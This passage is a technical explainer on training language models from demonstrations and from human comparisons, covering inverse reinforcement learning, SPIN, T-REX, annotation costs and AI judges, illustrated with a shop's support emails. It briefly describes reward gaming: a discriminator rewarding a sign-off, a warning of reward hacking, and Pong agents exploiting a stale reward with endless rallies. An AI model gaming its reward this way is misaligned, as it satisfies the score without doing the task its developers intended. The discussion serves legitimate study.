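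This is the forward KL divergence, which averages over the demonstrator's replies. The reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π_E), averages over the model's own replies. Suppose customers wrote in about broken goods, and the agents offered a refund 60% of the time, a replacement 30% and a voucher 10%. Both divergences are zero if the model matches these shares exactly. A model that always offers a refund has an infinite forward divergence, because it gives zero probability to two replies that the agents sent. Its reverse divergence is only log(1/0.6), or about 0.51.

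The opposite mistake is to send something the agents almost never would. A model might reply in the same proportions as the agents 95% of the time and otherwise blame the customer, which the agents do once in 10,000 emails. The forward divergence is then about 0.05 and the reverse about 0.26. SFT therefore pushes the model hard to cover everything the agents did but only weakly to avoid what they didn't do, which researchers call mass-covering behaviour. Reverse KL is mode-seeking, meaning it favours concentrating on the most typical replies. The difference matters because real models never match the demonstrator exactly.

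SFT also copies the vouchers. If a trainee sent them all by mistake, nothing in the loss marks them down.

SFT also does not produce a separate score for choosing among new replies, and the model's own log-probability is a poor substitute. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) extracted scores from SFT models and compared them with standard quality measures for summaries, translations and mathematics answers. The correlations were all between −0.05 and 0.04. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained a small model on only the preferred replies in HH-RLHF. On test pairs, this model gave the rejected reply a higher probability than the preferred one.

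### Inferring rewards from frequencies

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has to choose among many rewards under which the demonstrators' behaviour would be good. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal, as *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) points out.

Maximum-entropy IRL, a method from 2008, narrows the choice by assuming that demonstrators choose better options more often, though not always the best one, and that their behaviour is otherwise as random as possible (entropy measures randomness). For language models, researchers usually replace "as random as possible" with "as close as possible to the reference policy". The two assumptions are identical if the reference policy gives every reply the same probability, because the KL divergence is then a constant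 minus the entropy.

The demonstrator's policy now has the form of the best policy in the derivation of DPO, with π_E in place of π*, and the same rearrangement gives the reward:

$$
r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)
$$

Here β describes the demonstrator. An agent with a low β nearly always sends the best reply, while one with a high β stays close to the reference policy. Suppose refund, replacement and voucher are the only replies, the reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and β is 1. If we set the voucher's reward to zero, the refund's is log 6 and the replacement's is log 3, as shown in the third column below.

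| Reply | Share of agents' replies | Inferred reward | Share if the agents' β were 0.5 | Reward inferred from that share, assuming β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 60% | 1.79 | 78% | 3.58 |
| Replacement | 30% | 1.10 | 20% | 2.20 |
| Voucher | 10% | 0 | 2% | 0 |

With the first set of rewards, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a judge would prefer the refund to the replacement with probability 2/3, the refund to the voucher with probability 6/7, and the replacement to the voucher with probability 3/4. Nobody compared replies to produce these numbers, and they are correct only if judges want what agents send. If agents rarely offer vouchers because a manager has to approve them, the voucher's low share reflects the approval requirement rather than what customers want.

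β also has to be guessed, because it can't be determined from the archive. The last two columns show the case where the agents have the same rewards but a β of 0.5. They send the refund 78% of the time, and a learner who assumes β = 1 infers reward gaps twice as large as the true ones. The order stays the same, so best-of-N picks the same reply. Reinforcement learning with β = 1 also reproduces the agents' 78, 20 and 2%, because the doubled gaps and the doubled β cancel. But the predicted preference for the refund over the replacement rises from 2/3 to 4/5. And if the shop adds another term to the reward, such as a penalty for length, the learned part counts for twice as much as it should.

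Changing the reference policy can even change the order of the rewards. If it already offers a refund 80% of the time and the other two replies 10% each, the inferred rewards are −0.29 for the refund, 1.10 for the replacement and 0 for the voucher. The agents' favourite reply now scores lowest because the reference policy sends it more often than the agents do. These rewards are right for correcting that reference policy, but the shop would be wrong to use them alone to pick the best reply. If the reference policy were an SFT model that already matched the agents perfectly, every reply would get the same reward and there would be nothing left to learn.

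### The discriminator's score as a reward

In a real archive most emails appear once, with one reply, so there are no frequencies to count. A discriminator, a classifier that separates the agents' replies from the model's, can estimate the necessary ratio instead. Its use as a reward follows from reverse KL. Minimising KL(π‖π_E) is the same as maximising

$$
\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log\pi_E(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]
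$$

The expression in brackets would work as a reward, except that nobody knows π_E. Developers therefore train a classifier D on equal numbers of demonstrated and generated replies, so that it outputs the probability that a reply is a demonstration. The best possible classifier outputs the demonstrator's share of the combined probability, π_E/(π_E + π). The odds D/(1 − D) then equal π_E/π, which gives

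$$
r(x,y)=\log D(y\mid x)-\log\big(1-D(y\mid x)\big)=\log\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}
$$

If the model currently sends each of the three replies a third of the time, the classifier outputs 0.64 for the refund, 0.47 for the replacement and 0.23 for the voucher. The corresponding rewards are 0.59, −0.11 and −1.20. A positive reward means the agents send the reply more often than the model does.

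These rewards go out of date as the model changes. Suppose training on them takes the model too far, so that it offers refunds 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. A newly fitted classifier gives the refund −0.41, the replacement 1.79 and the voucher 0.69, which pushes the model back. Training therefore alternates between the two networks:

1. The current policy generates replies to prompts from the archive.
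2. The discriminator trains on these replies and the agents' replies.
3. PPO or GRPO updates the policy, with the discriminator's score as the reward.
4. The cycle repeats with the updated policy.

When the policy matches the agents, the best classifier outputs 0.5 for everything and all the rewards are zero. Each round of the loop requires new responses from the model but no new human labels.

The classifier can use any difference between the two sets of replies, including differences that don't matter. If every demonstration ends with "Warmest wishes, Dana" and no generated reply does, the classifier can separate them perfectly by the sign-off alone. It then gives about the same low score to a helpful reply and a useless one if both lack the sign-off. Sun and van der Schaar warn that using such a score naively leads to reward hacking.

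Training two networks against each other is also known to be unstable. Wulfmeier and colleagues tried generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a 2016 version of this loop. With T5, an older Google language model, they had to start from an SFT model and add terms to the loss. With the newer PaLM 2, they found GAIL very hard to stabilise.

### Fitting the reward by maximum likelihood

Li and colleagues derive a similar loop differently. They look for the reward whose best policy gives the demonstrations the highest probability. This is a bilevel problem, where one optimisation contains another. The inner optimisation finds the best policy for each candidate reward under the usual KL penalty, and the outer one adjusts the reward until that policy fits the demonstrations.

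Solving the inner problem from scratch after every small adjustment would be far too slow. But its solution has a known formula, and the logarithm of that formula is log π_ref + r/β − log Z. Differentiating the average over the demonstrations gives

$$
\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}(\phi)=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_r}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big]\Big)
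$$

where φ stands for the reward model's parameters and π_r for the best policy under the current reward. The first term raises the reward of demonstrated replies. The second, which comes from log Z, lowers the reward of the policy's own replies. Starting with zero reward for all three replies and β at 1, a step of size 1 adds the agents' share minus the policy's share to each. The rewards become 0.27, −0.03 and −0.23, and the best policy's shares move from a third each to 42.6, 31.6 and 25.8%. Further steps continue until the shares reach 60, 30 and 10%.

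With an unrestricted reward and exact optimisation, the bilevel problem has the same solution as SFT, because any policy is the best one for some reward, provided that the reference policy gives every reply some probability. Li and colleagues show a difference between SFT and IRL in an example where the reward is limited to a range from 0 to R and only one of three possible replies appears in the data. SFT gives that reply all the probability, while IRL leaves some for the other two. When R/β is 2, IRL gives the demonstrated reply 79%, and this share approaches 100% as the limit rises.

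Any advantage of reward learning must therefore come from how imperfect networks learn from limited data. A reward model may generalise to new replies better than a policy trained to copy the demonstrations, and the policy is also trained on its own text. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers both as hypotheses for the advantage of RLHF over SFT.

In practice, Li and colleagues trained the reward model once over the whole dataset and then trained the policy, because alternating between the two took a lot of compute. Zeng and colleagues repeated the full cycle. In each round they paired every demonstration with a reply from the current policy, labelled the demonstration "preferred", and trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on the pairs. They then updated the policy against it. This is almost the same as RLHF, except that a rule assigns the labels.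 The rule is wrong whenever the policy's reply is better than the demonstration, which should happen more often as the policy improves.

### Doing without a separate reward model

DPO folds the reward into the policy, and the same can be done with demonstrations. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, call their version self-play fine-tuning (SPIN). In round t, the current policy π_t generates a reply y′ to each prompt in the SFT dataset. Training then minimises

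$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPIN}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{*}\mid x)}{\pi_t(y^{*}\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]
$$

where y* is the demonstration. This is DPO's loss, with the demonstration in place of the preferred reply, the policy's own reply in place of the rejected one, and λ in the role of β. The result becomes π_{t+1}, which generates the replies for the next round and serves as its reference policy. The name comes from the idea of a game in which the new policy has to tell the demonstrations from the old policy's replies.

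Chen and colleagues prove that, for a suitable λ, training stops only when the policy matches the demonstrations. They also derive the result of a round in which the loss reaches its exact minimum:

$$
\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}
$$

If the shop's model starts by sending each reply a third of the time, it reaches 60, 30 and 10% in one round with λ = 1. With λ = 2 it gets only part of the way, to 47, 33 and 19%. With λ = 0.5 it overshoots to 78, 20 and 2%, then returns to a third each in the next round, and would alternate between the two forever. Real training stops well short of the exact minimum, so this alternation need not happen, but the formula shows why Chen and colleagues recommend a larger λ as the policy gets close to the data.

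SPIN is also a special case of the bilevel method. Li and colleagues show this by writing the reward as a log-ratio of policies. Their version, implicit reward-learning fine-tuning (IRFT), generates new replies more often during training than SPIN does. Both methods need no more memory than SFT, but they take extra time to generate the replies.

Wulfmeier and colleagues found a way to avoid generating replies as well. SFT matches the demonstrator's choice of token in each situation. They also try to match how often each situation arises, and after a long derivation they arrive at the following loss over demonstrated tokens:

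$$
\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')}\Big[\lambda\big(v(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\,v(s')\big)^2-\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big]
$$

Here s is the text so far, a is the next token in the demonstration and s′ is the text with that token added. The value v, which the program computes from the model's raw outputs, estimates how much reward is still to come. The factor γ discounts later rewards, and the last term is SFT's loss. The expression in round brackets is proportional to the reward for this token that would make the model's policy optimal, and penalizing its square keeps these implied rewards small. Setting λ to zero gives plain SFT, while a larger λ ties each token more closely to what follows.

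In its basic form, this method needs no new labels or responses, so it is offline in both senses. An update of the largest model timed took 1,355 milliseconds, compared with 1,031 for SFT. Generating a batch of responses would have added about 1,800 milliseconds.

### The gains over SFT

Three of the studies measured the effect on conversational models with 7 billion parameters, using the Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard score is the average of six tests of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and school mathematics.

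| Study | Method | Starting SFT model | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | SPIN | 58.14 | 63.16 |
| Li and colleagues | IRFT | 59.48 | 61.03 |
| Zeng and colleagues | separate reward model, two rounds | 60.03 | 62.76 |

More SFT probably wouldn't have produced the same gains, because Chen and colleagues found that further passes over the dataset added less than a point. The smallest gain in the table comes from the best of the six IRFT and SPIN settings that Li and colleagues tried. Its score of 61.03 is 0.01 above that of their SPIN run, a negligible difference.

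SPIN's results vary a lot between teams. After two rounds, Chen and colleagues had gained about 4 points, and Li and colleagues gained 1.5 with the same starting model. Zeng and colleagues used a different starting model, and the later of their two SPIN versions was slightly worse than the SFT model because its score in mathematics had fallen from 40% to 25%. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers in two-turn conversations out of 10, that version scored 3.29, the SFT model 5.37, and Zeng and colleagues' own method 6.60. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its competitors, so these comparisons probably make SPIN look worse than it is, but they do show that it can fail badly.

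Language models wrote the demonstrations in these experiments. All three teams used UltraChat, which Chen and colleagues note is a set of dialogues from OpenAI's models. For a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues had a model with 6.9 billion parameters write 10,000 summaries of Reddit posts, then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on them. Reward learning raised the small model's win rate against its teacher from 24% to 33%, as judged by a version of GPT-4. But the teacher had been through RLHF, so human preferences had shaped the demonstrations. These results are good evidence that a learned reward extracts more than SFT from a stronger model's output, but weaker evidence about a shop with five years of emails by human agents of varying skill.

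The learned rewards are more accurate on some tasks than on others. Zeng and colleagues tested theirs on RewardBench, a public collection of reply pairs in which one reply is known to be better. After two rounds, the reward model picked the better reply in 70% of cases, up from 56% for the model it started from. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 88% on reasoning but fell from 62% to 49% on safety, which is no better than guessing. Perhaps ordinary helpful dialogues contain too few examples of when to refuse.

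Wulfmeier and colleagues worked with smaller models and found small gains in summarising, mathematics and translation. The clearer benefit was that their models gave more diverse responses of similar quality. The gains were larger when the demonstrations were long or few. On the smallest sets of news summaries, SFT models got worse with continued training because they memorised the data, while models trained with the new loss didn't.

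They also tested a version that mixed in the model's own responses. It increased diversity further but barely improved task performance, which is surprising given the argument that SFT's errors compound because the model never trains on its own text. Their explanation is that a language model can't take back a bad token, so training on its own text can teach it only a limited amount about recovering from one. The model's own responses did matter for the quality of the reward. With them, the extracted reward had a correlation of 0.64 with a standard measure of summary quality and 0.43 with one for translation. For mathematics the correlation was only 0.17, probably because the mathematics score depends only on the final number.

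### Demonstrations without the reasoning

Current models often write pages of reasoning before they answer, but demonstrations rarely include any. An archive of solved problems or published poems shows the results without the attempts and corrections behind them. SFT on the answers trains the model to produce them immediately. Letting the model reason first while still maximising the probability of the demonstrated answer would require summing that answer's probability over every possible chain of reasoning, which is impossible in practice.

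*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) avoids the sum by learning a reward for the answer alone. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen whatever reasoning leads to high-scoring answers. The paper starts with the gradient used in the bilevel method, but replaces the usual scoring network with a critic, a language model that reasons before it gives a verdict.

The first critic classified one answer at a time as the expert's or the policy's. This made training unstable because, once the policy is good, the critic can only guess, and the policy then learns from noise. The final version compares an expert answer and a policy answer, both unlabeled, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns 1 point for picking correctly, and the policy earns 1 point when the critic picks its answer. A tie gives each a fraction of a point. If the critic's fraction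 is 0.55, for example, declaring a tie is its best option whenever its chance of picking correctly is below 55%.

The same language model plays both roles, which saves memory, and the critic trains on pairs from earlier rounds as well as new ones. Cai and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For the first two tasks in the table, they could also run reinforcement learning with a program that checks the answers. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for poetry, where they are the percentage of times GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

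| Task and model size | Before training | SFT | Reward from demonstrations | Reward from an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers, 1.5 billion | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| General mathematics, 7 billion | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | not possible |

These gains are much larger than those on the leaderboard. SFT made the 7-billion-parameter model slightly worse at general mathematics. On the number puzzle, the model trained with the learned reward began to try combinations and backtrack when a result was too high, which the SFT model didn't do. Raising the reasoning limit from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens increased the learned-reward model's accuracy to 61.3%, while the SFT model stayed at 40.7% whatever the limit.

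Pairing demonstrations with the policy's own answers isn't enough to get these results. Cai and colleagues also ran three rounds of DPO on such pairs, which is close to SPIN, and scored 36.9% in general mathematics and 5.1% in poetry. The critic's design also matters. In mathematics with the smallest model, the full method scored 41.3% and SFT scored 35.7%. Removing the critic's reasoning lowered the full method's score to 35.9%, and removing the pairs from earlier rounds lowered it to 35.4%, so either change brought it down roughly to SFT's level.

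The results on the mathematics tasks may overstate how well the method works in general. A critic that sees two answers side by side can check whether they agree, and when only one answer is correct, matching the expert's answer is almost as informative as matching an answer key. A poem has no single correct answer, so the rise from 5.9% to 25.0% on poetry is more relevant to a shop's emails. That result depends on the judgments of a single language model.

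The trained critic is also useful when the model is answering questions. Cai and colleagues had a model produce 16 answers and used the critic to choose between them in a knockout tournament. This raised the smallest model's accuracy in general mathematics from about 41% to 53.6%. SFT offers no comparable way to choose between answers because it yields no score.

### Can the result be better than the demonstrator?

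A policy that matches the agents perfectly is only as good as the agents are on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of demonstrations limits how well SPIN can perform, because training stops once the policy matches the data. The discriminator has the same limitation. Its reward is the log of π_E/π, so a reply better than any the agents wrote would score badly because they never wrote it.

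The shop could train a policy on the inferred rewards of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 with β at 0.5 instead of 1. That policy offers refunds 78% of the time and vouchers only 2%. If refunds really are the best reply and vouchers the worst, it does better than the average agent because it avoids most of the agents' occasional mistakes. It still can't do better than an agent who always offers refunds. And if the most common reply is common because it's quick to write, lowering β makes the service worse.

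The win rates reported so far are consistent with a ceiling set by the quality of the demonstrations. The poems beat the experts' 25% of the time, and the small summariser beat its teacher 33% of the time. A model that matched its demonstrator would win about half its comparisons.

Trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX), introduced by Brown and colleagues in 2019, can outperform the demonstrator by learning from demonstrations ranked from worst to best, all of which may be poor. It learns a reward for each situation, training with the Bradley-Terry loss so that higher-ranked demonstrations get higher total rewards. Unlike ordinary IRL, which fits a reward that justifies what the demonstrator did, T-REX fits one that explains why some demonstrations were better than others. If that explanation is right, the reward should also apply to attempts better than any in the data.

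Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on simulated robots that had to run forward as fast as possible. They saved a robot's policy at regular intervals while it was learning to run, recorded one attempt from each saved policy, and kept only the worst attempts, in some cases just nine. They then trained the reward model on 5,000 pairs of short clips from these attempts. If the faster attempts rank higher, the reward model can learn that forward movement is good, and reinforcement learning can then train a robot to run faster than in any demonstration. Across these tasks and a set of Atari games, T-REX often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

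Extrapolation is easy when the goal is to run faster. With emails, a reward learned from rankings where two apologies beat one may score ten even higher. The robot experiments also took their rankings from the true scores, which the shop doesn't have. T-REX can outperform its demonstrations because it also learns from their ranking, a form of preference data that plain demonstrations don't provide.

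The shop may be able to get a rough ranking without paying annotators. Brown and colleagues found that T-REX can learn from watching a beginner improve, by treating later attempts as better than earlier ones. If the archive has dates, the shop could similarly assume that each agent's fifth-year work is better than their first-year work. It could also use customer ratings, though a customer may give a high rating only because their problem was easy.

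## What does each kind of data cost, and what does it buy?

A person can compare two replies faster than they can write one, but developers have usually bought far more comparisons than written replies. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from comparisons of short video clips, without demonstrations. InstructGPT used both kinds of data, as did Meta's 2023 chat model, which *Llama 2* (2023) describes in unusual detail.

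| Project | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | none | 700 per task |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | none | 5,500 per game |
| InstructGPT | about 13,000 | 33,000 rankings, or roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs |
| Llama 2 | 27,540 | 1,418,091 |

Meta's team collected about 51 comparisons for every demonstration and added some 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets. It had checked 180 human-written demonstrations against the SFT model's own responses and was surprised to find that the model's were often as good. More demonstrations of that quality would have improved the model little, so the team put more of its annotation effort into comparisons. The reward model's accuracy was still rising as new batches of comparisons came in.

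### The price of a label

Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. The team estimated that the 5,000 labels for an Atari run took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, which is less than a cent per label. The computing for that run cost about $25.

Text takes longer. The responses in Meta's comparisons averaged 234 tokens, or about 175 English words. Reading two of them at 240 words a minute takes about 90 seconds, which costs 37 cents at $15 an hour, excluding the cost of checking the work.

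Published prices are of the same order. In the blog post *The Economics of Alignment*, jmamath assumes 30 to 67 cents per pair. *RLHF for Enterprise LLMs*, a guide from the annotation vendor NextWealth, gives 10 to 50 cents for a general comparison and $1.50 to $8 or more for a task that needs legal, medical or financial expertise. Digital Divide Data, another vendor, puts general comparisons anywhere from well under a dollar to several dollars. Because these figures come from vendors and a blogger, they are useful only as order-of-magnitude estimates.

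Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would have cost between $425,000 and $950,000 at 30 to 67 cents each. The actual cost was probably higher, because the annotators also wrote the prompts and the dialogues averaged almost four turns. Lambert says getting the most out of human data costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

The price of a written response depends mainly on the writer's time. If a support agent on $25 an hour needs 12 minutes for a careful reply, the reply costs $5, the same as 7 to 17 comparisons at jmamath's prices. A reply that takes a specialist an hour at $100 an hour costs twenty times as much as the agent's.

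Zhu and Kang argue in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that human data now costs more than computing in this part of training. They cite a Bloomberg report that Scale AI, a large annotation company, had about $870 million in revenue in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025. Those figures show how large the market has become, but not what the data for any single model cost.

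### Why one batch of comparisons goes stale

A reward model learns about the kinds of responses its judges saw, but training then moves the policy towards other kinds. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites a training run for Anthropic's Claude in which responses had become, on average, more than e²⁵ (about 72 billion) times as likely as under the starting policy. A dataset sampled from the starting policy would contain practically none of these responses, and so practically no judgements of them.

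Christiano and colleagues tested a reward learned entirely from comparisons gathered at the beginning of training. It captured only part of the task, and policies that maximised it behaved strangely. In the tennis-like game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same rally repeated endlessly.

Meta therefore collected comparisons in weekly batches, always including responses from the latest models, and trained five successive versions of its chat model. Annotators also compared each new version with the previous one, which tested for regressions at no extra cost. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar cycle, except that the reward model trained on all the preference data collected so far, while DPO used only the latest batches. This is probably because DPO raises the probability of the recorded responses themselves, and an older model's best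 answer may no longer be worth imitating.

How much the fresh labels add depends on how far the policy moves. Christiano and colleagues' agents started from random behaviour, so early clips looked nothing like later ones. A language model starts from SFT, and a KL penalty limits how far it moves from there. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between responses from supervised models, with only some from models after reinforcement learning, yet labelers still clearly preferred the final model to the SFT model. A team that wants modest changes to a good model might need only one or two batches of labels.

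Dong and colleagues call human feedback "extremely expensive", so they train a reward model on public preference data and use it to label the policy's new responses in each round. This adds no new human information, but they cite several projects in which such labels still improved the policy. Like Zeng and colleagues, they suspect that a reward model generalises better than a policy. But if the reward model is wrong about some new kind of response, every new label on that kind of response will repeat the mistake.

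Demonstrations don't go stale in this way. A discriminator needs fresh replies from the policy in every round, but no new human ones. In their 2024 paper, Sun and van der Schaar count this among the main advantages of demonstrations. Both kinds of data go out of date if the shop changes its rules on returns.

### How much one label tells

Information theory puts a ceiling on what a comparison can teach. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely beforehand. A comparison has two possible answers, so even a perfect judge supplies at most one bit. If the judge picks the better response with probability p, whichever it is, the limit falls to

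$$
1-H(p),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)
$$

H(p) is the uncertainty that remains after the judge chooses. A judge who is right 90% of the time leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so each choice supplies at most 0.53 bits, while a judge who chooses at random supplies none.

Nobody can observe p directly, but published agreement rates give an estimate. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group, who produced no training data and took no screening test, and they agreed 77.3% of the time. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data, reports agreement of almost 80% among its own annotators and 60 to 75% elsewhere.

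| Agreement between two judges | Implied accuracy of each | Most bits per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 0.15 |
| 72.6% | 84% | 0.36 |
| 77.3% | 87% | 0.44 |
| 80% | 89% | 0.49 |

At InstructGPT's agreement rate, it takes almost three comparisons to provide as much information as one from a perfect judge. At 60% agreement, it takes almost seven, so a cheap annotator can easily cost more per bit of information than a careful one.

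The calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard, but real pairs vary in difficulty. Suppose judges are always right on half the pairs and guess at random on the rest. They agree 75% of the time, for which the formula gives 85% accuracy and 0.40 bits per label. Each label would actually provide an average of 0.5 bits to someone who knew which pairs were easy, but only 0.19 bits to someone who didn't.

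Meta's annotators supplied some of that knowledge by marking their chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or unsure). Two directions and four degrees make eight possible labels, which raises the most information a label can carry to three bits. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted the choice in 81% of cases marked "significantly better" and 55% of those marked "negligibly better" or unsure. The team also used these degrees in training, requiring a wider gap between the two responses' scores when the preference was stronger.

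A comparison also provides less information when its result is predictable. If the reward model correctly gives one reply a 95% chance of winning, even a perfect judge adds only 0.29 bits on average. Christiano and colleagues tried to avoid wasting labels by training several reward models and sending people the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

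A ranking of nine responses produces 36 pairs, but it carries at most 18.5 bits of information because there are only 362,880 possible orders. If A beat B and B beat C, for example, comparing A with C adds nothing new. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all their rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They fixed this by keeping the pairs from each ranking together in one training step.

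By the same measure, a demonstration contains far more information than a comparison. The information in a written reply is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it beforehand. If the tokens in a 234-token reply average two bits each, equivalent to a probability of one in four per token, the reply contains 468 bits, or as much as about 1,300 comparisons at 0.36 bits each.

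Most of those bits describe the agent's wording, down to "Warmest wishes, Dana". If the kitchen shop's agents offer refunds, replacements and vouchers 60, 30 and 10% of the time, identifying the agent's choice takes only 1.3 bits on average. When an agent offers a refund, the record also doesn't show whether a voucher would have been nearly as good or would have lost the customer. A comparison gives only a fraction of a bit, but that information is about which reply the judge preferred, though the judge may have preferred it for its length.

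An edited response can serve as both a preference label and a demonstration. For Llama 3, annotators edited some of the preferred responses, so part of the data ranks the edited version above the chosen response and the chosen response above the rejected one. Comparing the edited version with the original also shows which parts the annotator thought needed changing.

### Recognising a good answer and writing one

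Preferences have a clear advantage when nobody can produce the behaviour. Christiano and colleagues wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. It would be very hard for a person to demonstrate one by controlling each joint, but anyone can tell which of two clips looks more like a backflip. From 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat.

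*Llama 2* extends the argument to writing. A model trained with SFT copies the annotators' worst replies and is limited by the skill of their best writers. According to Meta's team, people judge more consistently than they write, and they can judge text that they couldn't have written. The team also suggests that RLHF is what makes language models write better than their annotators, but reports no experiment that separates this hypothesis from other explanations.

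Good behavior can also be hard to recognize. With human labels, Christiano and colleagues' method never got past the first level of the Atari game Q*bert, possibly because one or two seconds of play are hard to interpret. Long or technical answers are hard to judge too. Checking a contract clause, for example, may take almost as much expertise as drafting one, which is consistent with the vendors' higher prices for expert comparisons.

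Judging also gets harder as responses get better. When Meta's team asked three people to rate the helpfulness of each pair of responses, their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was higher when one model was clearly better than when the two were similar in quality. Agreement on whether a response was unsafe reached 0.92 for the Llama 2 models, which rarely broke the rules. So a team whose model is already good pays the same price per comparison but learns less from it, unless it finds better judges or clearer criteria.

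### Who paid for the demonstrations?

Demonstrations are appealing largely because many of them already exist. Besides customer support transcripts, Sun and van der Schaar point to health records, which pair a patient's history with a doctor's diagnosis or prescription. A hospital can train a model on its own records without showing them to outside annotators or to a commercial model. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue argues that most of the world's useful data is in private collections, and that AI companies will pay heavily to license it or to have experts write more.

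But private records can also contain preferences. A chat product collects a signal every time a user clicks "Regenerate" (tianpan.co, 2026). The click is weaker evidence than an annotator's choice, since the user may only have been curious to see another version. In their 2025 review, Sun and van der Schaar themselves note that OpenAI's users continuously give it preference data. The kitchen shop has no such data yet, because its archive contains only human agents' replies, with no rejected alternatives.

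Existing records may need preparation before they can be used for training. Ouyang and colleagues removed personal information from their training prompts and limited each user to 200 prompts. Quality also matters. Meta's team got notably better results when it set aside millions of demonstrations from other sources and used a much smaller set of its own.

Research papers make demonstrations look cheaper than they are. In most of the conversational experiments described earlier, the demonstrations came from a stronger language model. Interconnects' *We aren’t running out of training data* puts the cost of such an instruction dataset at "$10 or so" for an open-source project. (The largest companies spend more than $10 million, but on synthetic text at the scale of pretraining, the first stage of training.) The $10 doesn't include what the stronger model's developer spent, which may well cover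 many human comparisons. A company building a product this way also has to check the provider's terms of service, which may forbid training competing models on the outputs.

Even the shop's own archive was expensive to produce. At 12 minutes per reply and $25 an hour, 10,000 replies took 2,000 hours and cost $50,000 in wages. The shop can leave that out of its budget because it had to answer the emails anyway. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the ordinary text that 64 language models first learned from, and concludes that this should be the largest cost of building a model. Developers seldom pay the people who wrote existing text, which is why it looks cheap.

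### AI judges and borrowed reward models

Because human preferences are expensive, the usual solution is to have a language model make the comparisons, which is known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). jmamath says this cuts the cost by a factor of 11, so a comparison that costs 67 cents from a person would cost about 6 cents. The post also describes a 2025 version of *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, in which a model judged its own responses and produced 10,906 training pairs over three rounds.

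AI judges still need information about what people want. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built a family of open reward models, gave language models nearly the same written guidelines as its human annotators. Each prompt also included up to eight labelled examples from a vetted "gold" set. A small amount of careful labelling can thus guide a much larger number of cheap labels.

*TaP* compared human and AI judges on 300 pairs of responses. Language models agreed with people about 80% of the time or more, and 90.3% in the best case, while people agreed with one another slightly less than 80% of the time. A model can agree with people more often than they agree with one another, as the arithmetic above shows. If each person is right 89% of the time, a perfect judge would agree with them 89% of the time, and 90.3% is within sampling error of that on 300 pairs.

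The same result could also come from shared biases, such as a common taste for longer answers. The language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, but this would imply 95% accuracy only if their errors were independent, and models trained on similar text probably make similar mistakes. For the same reason, a second model's opinion may add little.

Training a model on preference data can also work better than prompting it to judge responses. When Dong and colleagues prompted Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model to judge difficult chat responses, it picked the better one 44% of the time, which is worse than chance. A reward model built from the same model and trained on public preference data scored 65%. On reasoning, the score rose from 74% to 86%. Today's best models judge far better than that small 2024 model, so the gap may be smaller now.

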